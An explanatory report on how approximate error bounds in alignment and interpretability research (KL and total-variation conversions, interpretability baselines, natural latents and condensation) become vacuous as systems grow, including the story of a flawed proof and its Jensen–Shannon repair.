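# When approximate guarantees become vacuous as the modeled system grows

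## What an approximate guarantee is and how it can become empty

An approximate guarantee is a statement that some property holds up to a stated error, usually written ε. Research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) relies heavily on such statements. Researchers show, for example, that a simple explanation matches a network's behavior to within ε, that a small part of a network recovers 90% of what the whole does on some task, or that a trained model stays within so many bits of a model that people already trust. Exact versions of these claims are almost never true of a real network, so without the allowance for error there would be little to prove. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth builds this allowance into the definitions of a theory about variables that capture what the parts of a system share.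 In this theory, a distribution has a given structure to within ε when its KL divergence from a distribution with exactly that structure is at most ε.

If the allowed error ε is large enough, an approximate guarantee holds for anything and so excludes nothing. Such a bound is called vacuous, a term that learning theorists made common. A bound that is informative for a small system can become vacuous for a large one, because many kinds of error grow with the number of parts or the amount of information in the system. Whether this happens, and how soon, depends on how the error is measured.

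### Entropy, mutual information and two distances

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a variable's value. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in their textbook on information theory, explain it with a guessing game. An unknown letter is *a* with probability 1/2, *b* with probability 1/4, and *c* or *d* with probability 1/8 each. A player who asks "is it *a*?", then "is it *b*?", then "is it *c*?" needs 1.75 questions on average, which is the fewest possible. The entropy, H(X) = Σ p·log₂(1/p), is also 1.75 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a hundred independent fair coins have 100 bits, since the entropies of independent variables add.

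H(X|Y) measures the uncertainty about X that remains once another variable Y is known. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits of information that one variable provides about the other. If X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of it with an 11% chance of being wrong, about half a bit of uncertainty about X remains, so Y carries about half a bit of information about X. Neither H(X|Y) nor I(X;Y) can exceed H(X). A proof that Y leaves at most 10 bits of uncertainty about X is therefore empty if X had only 8 bits to begin with.

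KL divergence measures the inefficiency caused by a wrong belief. Suppose the player in the guessing game thinks all four letters are equally likely. The player would naturally halve the set with each question, which always takes two questions. A player who knew the true distribution P would need only 1.75 on average. Using the mistaken distribution Q therefore adds 0.25 bits per letter, which is the KL divergence of P from Q. The formula is KL(P‖Q) = Σ p·log(p/q). The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if Q gives probability zero to an outcome that is possible under P. Exchanging P and Q generally changes its value.

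Total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, so it can never exceed 1. For one flip of a fair coin and one flip of a coin with 55% heads, it is 0.05. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, describes it as the limit on how well any test can tell the two distributions apart from a sample. If the sample is equally likely to come from either distribution, any method of guessing which one it came from is right with probability at most ½ + ½·TV.

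### Three ways for a true bound to exclude nothing

An approximate guarantee is most plainly empty when its bound exceeds the largest possible value. "The probability of error is at most 1.3" is true of every system. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) computes bounds on how well versions of the language model Llama-2 generalize after low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small add-on to a frozen model. The "rank" sets the size of the add-on. The bound is 0.856 at rank 4 and 1.071 at rank 64, and any value of 1 or more is empty. The bound includes a term that grows with the square root of the rank and shrinks as the training data grow, so a smaller add-on or more data would bring the bound back below 1. *The Deterministic Horizon* treats any adaptation with a bound below 1 as "certified safe", which seems much too generous, since a bound of 0.856 rules out only the worst seventh of the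 scale.

A bound well inside the possible range can also be empty, if an object with no relevant content meets it too. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found, with the standard analysis of the day, brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model, with every weight set at random. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and trained a simple classifier on the activations to predict whether each review was favorable. The classifier did better than chance, although the network itself had never been trained.

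Some of these false findings disappear once researchers correct for the number of comparisons made. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the more persistent ones are effects that are large relative to chance but unremarkable relative to a random network. An interpretability score can therefore be statistically significant and still fail to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. This problem plausibly gets worse as networks grow, because large networks contain many redundant pathways that can each produce the same behavior, and a spurious explanation is more likely to fit when there are more candidates.

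The last way a guarantee can be empty is that it permits exactly the failure someone wants to exclude, even though the bound is below its maximum and no trivial object can meet it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If query i produces a harmful output with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful output in n queries is 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ), which rises toward 1 as n grows even if every pᵢ is tiny. If a model passes 1,000 randomly drawn test queries without a failure, we can conclude at the usual 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3% (own calculation). That bound still allows about three million failures in a billion queries.

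Jones and colleagues still use small tests to forecast risk at a larger scale. They estimate the probability that each test query elicits the harmful behavior, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did so once. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are not guarantees, and they are sensitive to which queries are in the test, but they estimate the quantity that matters at deployment.

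Guarantees that hold "in the limit" have the same weakness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) shows that, with enough computing power, a trained predictor approaches an ideal Bayesian one, and that a system using this predictor as a guardrail then inherits the safety of the ideal guardrail. But a limit doesn't restrict any particular training step, so the result is compatible with dangerous predictors during training. The paper raises this worry and proves a stronger theorem that covers every step, but this theorem requires an additional assumption that some readers may not accept.

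### Errors that add up

Physicists call a quantity extensive if combining two identical systems doubles it, as with mass, and intensive if it stays the same, as with temperature. A language model's error per token (the word fragments in which it processes text) is intensive, and its total error over a text is extensive. A model that loses 0.01 bits of accuracy per token loses 1,000 bits over 100,000 tokens. As the text gets longer, a fixed limit on the error per token permits an ever larger total, while a fixed limit on the total becomes harder to satisfy.

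*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how errors accumulate over long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, it completes H steps without error with probability p^H. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693 (own calculation). Reducing the error per step tenfold therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but it did not stay constant when the same study tested real language models. Models may also notice and correct their mistakes. The formula is therefore a useful first estimate that needs to be checked against the actual system.

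KL divergence is extensive, meaning that it adds across independent parts. If a system has two independent parts, with distributions P₁ and P₂ in one case and Q₁ and Q₂ in the other, the probability of a joint outcome is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum: log(p₁p₂/q₁q₂) = log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂). Averaging both sides gives KL(total) = KL(part 1) + KL(part 2). For n identical and independent parts, the total is n times the divergence of one part.

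Total variation distance cannot behave like this, because it is never more than 1. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) starts from the facts that the distance for the whole is at least the largest distance among the parts and at most their sum or 1, whichever is smaller. Knowing the distance for every part does not determine where the total falls between these limits. One of Kontorovich's constructions shows this by first comparing n coins that never land heads with n coins that each land heads with probability 1/n. A single head identifies the second set, and the total distance is above 0.63 for every n. The second comparison is between two sets of almost fair coins whose chances of heads also differ by 1/n per coin. Random variation hides this difference, and the total distance is at most 1/√n. With 10,000 coins, the per-coin distances are the same in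 both comparisons, but the total is above 0.63 in the first and at most 0.01 in the second.

For large systems with unequal parts, computing the total variation distance exactly is intractable in general, although good approximation algorithms exist. So researchers often calculate the KL divergence, which is easy to add up across the parts, and convert it into a bound on total variation. This conversion can make the bound empty.

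### A fair coin against a slightly biased one

Suppose one person flips a fair coin n times and another flips a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, also n times. For a single flip, the KL divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is ½·ln(0.50/0.55) + ½·ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.005 nats. The flips are independent, so the divergence between the two records of n flips is about 0.005·n nats.

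The best-known conversion is Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), with KL in nats. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, compares it with a less familiar one, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which Bretagnolle and Huber published in the late 1970s. As KL grows, Pinsker's bound grows without limit, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound approaches 1 but stays below it for any finite KL.

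The true distance is easy to approximate because only the number of heads matters. In 100 flips, the fair coin gives 50 heads on average and the other coin gives 55, each with a standard deviation of about 5. In 400 flips, the averages are 200 and 220, with a standard deviation of about 10. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n, so the averages go from one standard deviation apart to two. Replacing the distributions of both counts with normal curves, which *Limit Profiles for Reversible Markov Chains* (2020) justifies for large n, then gives the distance. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations from these formulas.

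| Flips | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker's bound | Bretagnolle–Huber bound | True distance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.501 | 0.628 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 2.010 | 1.003 | 0.931 | 0.68 |

Pinsker's bound is almost exact for one flip and reasonably accurate for a hundred. It passes 1 at the 398th flip, where the total divergence passes 2 nats, after which it is, in Canonne's words, "totally and utterly useless". The true distance at that point is only about 0.68, and a person who sees all 400 flips and makes the best possible guess will still name the wrong coin about 16% of the time. An empty bound is therefore not evidence that two distributions are far apart or close together.

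Cruder bounds become empty sooner. Adding up the distances for each flip gives 0.05·n, which reaches 1 at 20 flips, even though the true distance is then about 0.18. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) proves a bound for counts of heads that combines this sum with a term proportional to √n and a cap at 1. For these coins, the √n term reaches 1 at 100 flips. Three correct upper bounds on the same quantity therefore become empty at 20, 100 and 398 flips, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound never becomes empty.

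Two nats is a small divergence, less than three bits, and a calculation can reach it quickly. In one setting in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), each additional hidden bit can add ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the divergence. With one or two bits, Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound. With three, the divergence can reach 2.08 nats, which is past the crossover at about 1.6 nats, so the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality may be the better choice. For the two coins, the crossover comes at about 317 flips.

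*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on training language models with human feedback, takes whichever of the two bounds is smaller, using a slightly weaker form of Bretagnolle–Huber. In its simulations the combined bound always held, though at small divergences it was about ten times larger than the true distance. A bound that loose is less useful, but it is not empty. For example, a bound of 0.1 on a true distance of 0.01 still excludes nine tenths of the possible range.

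### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

An approximate guarantee can be misread if its units are unclear. The coins diverge by 0.005 nats per flip, or 0.007 bits. Tulsiani works in bits and therefore states Pinsker's inequality with an extra factor of ln 2. A reader who put bits into the version for nats would wrongly conclude that the bound becomes empty at 276 flips instead of 398. Similarly, "90% recovered" has no meaning unless the reader knows what counts as 0% and 100%. An error for the whole system also has different units from an error per token or per variable, even if both are written as ε.

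The error may grow with the length of a text, the number of layers or parameters, or the number of times people use the system, and a bound that stays stable as one of these increases can get worse as another does. The rate of growth matters as much as the direction. When the number of coin flips rises from 100 to 400, the KL divergence between the coins quadruples and Pinsker's bound doubles, while the true distance rises by less than a factor of two.

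The trivial baseline is the error or score of an object with no explanatory content. Depending on the case, that object could be a constant, a copy of the input or a random network, and the choice is not obvious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a family of comparisons, each isolating something different: the same architecture with random weights, a network with only one block reset, and a partly trained checkpoint. Beating a fully random network shows only that training matters to the result, so the proposed explanation could still be wrong.

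Finally, what decision depends on the answer? Suppose someone needs to identify the coin and can accept a 10% chance of error for either one. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 255 flips and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 204, while the real requirement is about 650 (own calculation, following Canonne's argument). Both bounds are low, but Pinsker's is closer. If the acceptable chance of error is one in a million, the real requirement rises to about 9,000 flips. Bretagnolle–Huber then gives about 2,470, while Pinsker's inequality gives 398, the most it can give for any acceptable error, however small.

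## Natural latents: when the allowed error lets any variable pass

Wentworth and David Lorell developed the theory of natural latents to find out when we can translate one agent's concept into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. The two models make identical predictions about two observable variables, X and Y, but they may explain them with different latent variables, which are variables inside a model that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

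The two agents might be a person and a neural network, or an old scientific theory and its successor. Agreement about predictions does not guarantee that one agent's concepts can be translated into the other's, because models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In practice, though, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word could refer to.

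The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a simple example of a natural latent. An observer can estimate it accurately from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Once the observer knows the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the other.

### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent Λ of two variables X and Y must satisfy two conditions. Mediation means that X and Y are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that X and Y each provide all the available information about Λ on their own.

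Redundancy comes in two versions. In the deterministic version, X completely determines Λ, and so does Y. In the stochastic version, Λ may contain some randomness, but someone who knows X learns nothing more about Λ from Y, and vice versa. With an allowed error of ε bits, the conditions are:

- Mediation: I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε
- Deterministic redundancy: H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε
- Stochastic redundancy: I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X|Y) ≤ ε

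I(X;Y|Λ) is the mutual information that remains between X and Y once Λ is known. Setting ε to zero gives the exact conditions. Each error is a KL divergence from the exact structure. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) shows that this divergence simplifies to H(Λ|X) for the condition that X determines Λ.

Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because once X is known, Y can add at most the information about Λ that X lacks. The reverse is false. In a draft from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell point out that attaching an unrelated coin flip to a stochastic natural latent produces another stochastic natural latent. The coin flip leaves the stochastic errors unchanged but adds one bit to each deterministic error. A separate, harder question is whether a good stochastic latent implies that some other, deterministic latent is almost as good.

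An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X always equals some function of Y, and X and Y are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate, so the theory's value depends heavily on the size of the allowed error, ε.

### A mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem connects two latents over the same observables. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies deterministic redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe that is the only connection between X and Y. If a piece of information is present at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe, so someone who looks inside the pipe can find it there too. In the approximate case the theorem gives

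H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors of Λ′.

The three terms come from a short derivation. If someone who knows Λ also learns X, at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain, because X almost determines Λ′. Their uncertainty before learning X is therefore at most ε_red bits plus whatever X reveals about Λ′. Given Λ, X reveals at most ε_med bits about Y, and at most ε_red bits more about Λ′ than about Y, because Y also almost determines Λ′. Adding the three amounts gives the bound.

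If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so any mediator that Bob uses must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X itself as his mediator, because X and Y are independent given X, or he could use Y for the same reason. So if every possible mediator determines Alice's latent, the latent can be recovered from X alone and from Y alone, which is the redundancy condition.

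The worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that median, most of which comes from coins with a bias close to 0.5. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

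The median carries one bit, so this guarantee leaves at most about an eighth of that bit unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell ask the reader to improve the bound to 0.058 bits by keeping the two redundancy errors separate. The derivation above gives this tighter bound directly, since one of the errors is zero. For someone who knows the bias, the true uncertainty about the median is about 0.041 bits (own calculation), so even the looser bound is within a factor of three of the true value.

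With one flip in each batch, the same theorem gives a vacuous bound. Two flips of such a coin agree two thirds of the time, so knowing one leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the other. Doubling this gives a bound of 1.84 bits on a variable that has only one bit (own calculation). Wentworth says that two single flips have no good natural latent because they do not contain enough data to identify the bias.

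### The constant and the copy

Some latents satisfy the conditions even though constructing them requires no insight into the system. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen work out the errors for two kinds of such latents. One is a constant. It has no entropy, so H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) are both zero and it satisfies redundancy perfectly. But it accounts for none of the information X and Y share, so its mediation error is all of I(X;Y).

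The other kind is a copy of one of the variables. If Λ is a copy of X, the mediation error is zero, because someone who knows X has nothing left to learn about it from Y. X determines the copy exactly, and Y determines it with an error of H(X|Y). Copying Y instead gives a single error of H(Y|X). Since all three latents are available for any X and Y, there is always a deterministic natural latent with an error of at most

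min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)].

The constant does best when X and Y are almost independent, and a copy does best when they are almost the same. If X is a fair coin flip and Y differs from it 1% of the time, a copy gives an error of 0.08 bits. If Y differs 30% of the time, the constant gives an error of 0.12 bits. The worst case is about 11%, where both errors are half a bit (own calculations).

This worst case is an instance of a general limit. I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) add up to H(X), so the smaller of the two is at most half of H(X), and the same argument applies to Y. Every pair of variables therefore has a natural latent to within half the entropy of either variable.

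Harwood and Gillen also searched numerically for the best deterministic latent for pairs of binary variables. When both values of each variable were equally likely, the smallest error matched the formula, so no latent they found did better than a constant or a copy. The formula was less accurate when the two values had very unequal probabilities.

The error of a constant latent can grow in proportion to the size of the system. If we take a thousand independent pairs of coins, where the coins in each pair disagree 11% of the time, the pairs share about 500 bits in total, so a constant qualifies as a natural latent if ε is 500. If the definition lets ε grow with the system's size or entropy in this way, a deterministic natural latent always exists, because a constant qualifies as one.

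When the conditions become vacuous, so does the translation guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent is a copy of X and Bob's is a constant. Alice's latent satisfies the conditions to within H(X|Y) and Bob's to within I(X;Y), but a constant contains nothing to translate. The theorem still holds, but with the redundancy errors kept separate, it only limits Alice's remaining uncertainty to I(X;Y) + 0 + H(X|Y). This sum equals H(X), the entire entropy of the latent that Alice wanted to recover.

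This can happen even when ε is small. The two single flips of Carol's coin share only 0.082 bits of information, so a constant is a natural latent over them to within 0.082 bits (own calculation). That error is small, but it equals all the information the flips share.

### How precise a concept can be

The trivial latents are a baseline for judging more serious ones. Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, so a useful latent over them should have an error well below that. The table compares five candidates. The translation bound, which is the sum of the two redundancy errors, limits how much of the latent's entropy could be missing from any exact mediator that Bob uses. All figures are in bits and were calculated for this report, mostly with normal approximations.

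| Latent | Entropy | Redundancy errors | Mediation error | Translation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 and 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Whether the coin favors heads | 1 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 2.9 | 0.08 |
| The bias in steps of 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.31 and 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| The bias in steps of 0.001 | 10.0 | 5.6 and 5.6 | almost 0 | 11.2 |
| A copy of the first batch | 726 | 0 and 722 | 0 | 722 |

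The bias in steps of 0.1 is clearly better than the trivial latents. Its largest error is about a quarter of the constant's, and the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains at least 2.7 of its 3.3 bits. The same bias in steps of 0.001 is worse than a constant, because 1,000 flips are far too few to measure it that finely. The translation bound then exceeds the latent's entropy, so it rules nothing out.

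*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* accordingly claims only that data determine a die's bias "to reasonable precision". Wentworth gives a more extreme example of the same problem. The exact frequencies of each outcome in a series of die rolls are a worse latent than the bias, because someone who knows them and all the rolls except one can deduce the missing roll by counting. The last digits of the frequencies contain information about individual rolls, which a natural latent should leave out.

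### An exact latent with a large trivial error

A commenter on Harwood and Gillen's post described a case in which the trivial latents have large errors and another latent is perfect. X and Y are strings of 2k random bits each. Their first k bits are identical and the rest are independent. The identical bits make I(X;Y) equal to k, and the independent bits make H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) equal to k as well. The best trivial latent therefore has an error of k bits, which is half the entropy of either string and the largest error the best trivial latent can have.

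The shared first half of the strings is an exact natural latent, because X and Y each determine it and the remaining bits are independent. With k = 1,000, the trivial error is 1,000 bits and the best error is zero. In one of their approaches, Harwood and Gillen had hoped to prove that no stochastic latent can have an error below some fixed fraction of the trivial error, but they accepted that this example rules that out.

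The example also shows that an error of many bits can be informative. Suppose each of the 1,000 shared bits has a 1% chance of being wrong in Y. The first 1,000 bits of X are then a natural latent to within 81 bits, while the best trivial latent has an error of 919 bits (own calculation). An error of 81 bits is therefore a strong result here, even though an error of 0.082 bits is worthless for the two coin flips. Anyone who reports an ε for a natural latent should also report the error of the best trivial latent for the same variables.

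### More than two observables

The definition of redundancy matters more when a system has many observables. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell require each observable alone to determine the latent. Their March draft required only that dropping any one observable lose no information about the latent. The September paper still includes an example that fits the weaker requirement better, in which any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias give almost the same estimate of the bias. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so under the stricter definition the bias is not a good natural latent over the individual rolls.

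Under the weaker definition, the variable can be a natural latent, but the theorem then gives a poor bound. Wentworth calls the bound "somewhat unimpressive, since it scales with the system size". It scales this way because there is one redundancy condition for each observable, and the proof adds up the errors from all of them.

For example, suppose Carol flips a coin 1,001 times, again with every bias equally likely, and Λ′ is the side that comes up more often. Any 1,000 of the flips determine Λ′ unless they are split 500 to 500, which happens with probability 1/1,001. In that case Λ′ depends on the missing flip, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The redundancy error for each flip is therefore 1/1,001 of a bit. The errors for all 1,001 flips add up to exactly one bit, the full entropy of Λ′, so the bound is vacuous. The same is true for any other odd number of flips (own calculation).

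Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to group the observables. They treat the first 500 die rolls as one observable and the second 500 as another, and apply the theorem for two observables. In the coin example, each half of the flips leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority. The two errors add up to a bound of about 0.08 bits, which excludes more than nine tenths of the possible range. The true uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits (own calculations). With more flips, the grouped bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, while the ungrouped bound stays at one bit.

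Grouping requires a stronger form of redundancy, since half of the system must be enough to determine the latent. The temperature of a gas and the bias of a die after many rolls meet this requirement. The requirement would exclude a fact that an observer can recover from 90% of the system but not from half of it. The choice of groups also matters, and the theory assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide the world into observables.

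### Error terms in condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation serves a similar purpose but covers a whole system of latents at once. In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The total amount of text fetched cannot be less than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions, and Eisenstat proved that any two approximately perfect condensations must approximately correspond to each other.

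In an example from *Elementary condensation* (2026), by Kirchner, a coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and three more coin flips each pick one of two words on that topic. The trivial baseline stores each word separately, using two bits per word. Answering a question about two words then requires reading four bits, although the pair has an entropy of only three, because the topic is read twice. Storing the topic once, tagged with all three words, removes the excess. With n words, a question about all of them requires reading 2n bits under separate storage, against an entropy of n + 1 (own calculation). An allowed error that grew by one bit per word would therefore let this trivial scheme pass as an approximate condensation.

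Kirchner avoids this problem by reporting scores relative to separate storage. In one test, Kirchner took features from the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, as it read random passages from the web. No extraction method differed from separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits. The relative scores make it clear that the features achieved little or nothing on this measure, which would be hard to tell from the total number of bits. The passages may still have had concepts in common, since the test looked only for information shared between fixed word positions.

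Errors also add up in approximate versions of Eisenstat's theorem. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) defines an "almost perfect" condensation with separate conditions on the size of the system of latents, on how well the observables determine them, and on their independence. To compare two such condensations, Eisenstat removes unwanted sets of observables one at a time, and each removal adds an error term. The size condition limits the number of removals. In the natural latents theorem, the number of terms depends on the number of observables, so condensation can give a tighter bound if a few latents describe a large system.

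Demski cautions that some systems have no perfect condensation, even approximately. Eisenstat calls many choices in the definition of an almost perfect condensation somewhat arbitrary, including the use of the same ε for different quantities, and suggests that the limits might need to be adapted to each system. Eisenstat also notes that any choice of limits would yield some agreement theorem. Such a theorem is therefore not evidence that its limits are tight enough to exclude separate storage or another trivial scheme.

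## The search for a natural latent bound that does not grow with the system

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that if two variables have a stochastic natural latent with error ε, they also have a deterministic one with an error of about ε. If the conjecture is true, the theory could do without stochastic latents, which are harder to work with because they can contain any amount of irrelevant noise.

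The conjecture is easy to prove when ε is zero. If an exact natural latent exists, then X and Y each determine some shared value and are independent given that value, which is itself a deterministic natural latent.

The approximate case is harder because rounding a latent, such as the bias of Carol's coin, makes it easier to recover from the data but leaves more of the shared information unexplained. A proof has to show that some function of the data keeps both errors small.

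Under the bounty's terms, an error of 2ε or 3ε would be acceptable, and larger multiples would be a matter of judgment. The bound had to shrink to zero with ε and hold for every ε, not just small values. The organizers also told one contestant that the problem becomes trivial if the error may grow with the system's size or entropy.

### The proof of August 2025

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty with their own proof. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave a bound of 9ε in two steps.

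One of the post's readers gave an example in which the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether the person in the room has goose pimples. If the two signs have nothing else in common, and either one reveals almost as much about the temperature as both together, then the temperature is an approximate stochastic natural latent. It is not a deterministic one, because neither sign reveals the exact temperature.

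The first step, called resampling, replaces the real temperature with one drawn at random from the temperatures typical for the mirror's current state. The replacement depends only on the mirror, so goose pimples provide no further information about it. This makes one of the two redundancy conditions hold exactly.

The second step adjusts this replacement until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if two values of such an optimal latent are both compatible with some state of the mirror, they imply exactly the same probabilities for all its states, so merging the two values increases none of the errors. Once all such values are merged, each state of the mirror is compatible with only one value, so the mirror determines the latent. In the example, the latent's two values would be roughly "temperatures at which the mirror fogs" and "temperatures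 at which it does not".

Merging adds no error, so the size of the bound depends mainly on resampling. Wentworth and Lorell had analyzed that step separately in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). For nearby distributions, KL divergence is approximately proportional to the square of the Hellinger distance, which is a straight-line distance. Three steps, each with a Hellinger distance of at most √ε, connect the resampled distribution to the one required by the other redundancy condition. The total distance is therefore at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

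This argument works only for small errors, and the bounty required a bound for all errors. Wentworth and Lorell therefore shrank the errors of any latent by replacing it with a version that reveals its value with some small probability and is otherwise blank. All the errors shrink in proportion to that probability, so the ratio between them stays the same. A bound of 9 on the ratio for very small errors would therefore also hold for larger ones.

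### Why the ratio has no limit

Harwood and Gillen worked through the proof for about 20 hours, hoping to improve the constant, and in October 2025 they found a fatal mistake. The shrinking trick makes the difference between two probabilities small but leaves their ratio unchanged, and the Hellinger approximation requires a ratio close to 1. If one distribution gives a rare outcome 100 times the probability that the other does, the KL divergence is more than twice the approximate value, however rare the outcome becomes (own calculation).

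They also found a counterexample in which resampling made the error more than ten times larger. The bound would have failed even with the mediation error included, since another of their examples still had a ratio of about 9.8. With Lorell's help, they then strengthened the counterexamples so that the ratio had no upper limit.

A small example shows how this can happen (own calculation). X is a fair coin flip. If X is heads, a second fair coin decides whether Λ is 0 or 1, and if X is tails, Λ is always 0. Y is a copy of X, except that one tails in a million is wrongly recorded as heads. Someone who knows X learns nothing more about Λ from Y. In the wrongly recorded cases, someone who knows only Y thinks Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, although it is certain to be 0. The error is one bit in each of these cases, and they make up one in two million flips, so the average error is 0.0000005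 bits.

If we resample Λ from Y, the new latent is 1 in half of the wrongly recorded cases, even though X is tails. Someone who knows only X assigns this a probability of one in two million, so each occurrence has a surprisal of about 21 bits. Averaged over all flips, the error is about ten times its earlier value. If the recording mistake happens once in a trillion tails instead, the ratio is about 20, and it keeps rising as the mistake becomes rarer. The theorem assumes that every combination of values is possible, but giving the impossible ones a tiny probability would barely change these figures.

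Numerical tests had failed to reveal the problem. Wentworth and Lorell's search had suggested a worst case of about 8, just inside the proven bound. Both pairs of researchers had found violations, but almost all the probability in these cases was on a single outcome, and they mistook the violations for rounding errors. Gillen spent a full day looking for an error in the code before reconsidering. One of the later counterexamples used a probability of 10⁻⁹¹, which a search of ordinary-looking distributions would never reach.

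Wentworth and Lorell initially thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. Within days they proved a related result, that applying both redundancy conditions in turn produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most the sum of the two separate errors. But this result averages over the original distribution, while the failed step needed an average over the resampled one, where events that are almost impossible under the original can be more likely.

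### A repair with a ceiling of one bit

At the end of October 2025, Lorell repaired the resampling step by changing the measure of error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* compares each of two distributions, U and V, with their average:

JS(U‖V) = ½·KL(U‖(U+V)/2) + ½·KL(V‖(U+V)/2)

The average of U and V gives every outcome at least half the probability that either one gives it, so an outcome that is likely under U or V cannot be nearly impossible under the average. In the example with the misrecorded coin, resampling multiplies the Jensen–Shannon error by only about 1.8, however rare the mistake is (own calculation).

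The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Lorell could therefore add up short moves, as in the failed proof, but without an approximation. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the two redundancy errors and ε_med the mediation error. Resampling from X makes the first redundancy error zero and the second at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². The same formula with ε_med in place of ε₂ bounds the new mediation error. Both new errors are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med).

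However, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed one bit. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether a sample is drawn from U or V. The divergence is the information the sample provides about the flip, which is at most one bit. Lorell's simpler bound is therefore uninformative once the three original errors add up to 0.2 bits. If they are equal, this happens at about 0.07 bits each, while the more detailed formulas remain informative up to 0.11 bits each (own calculations).

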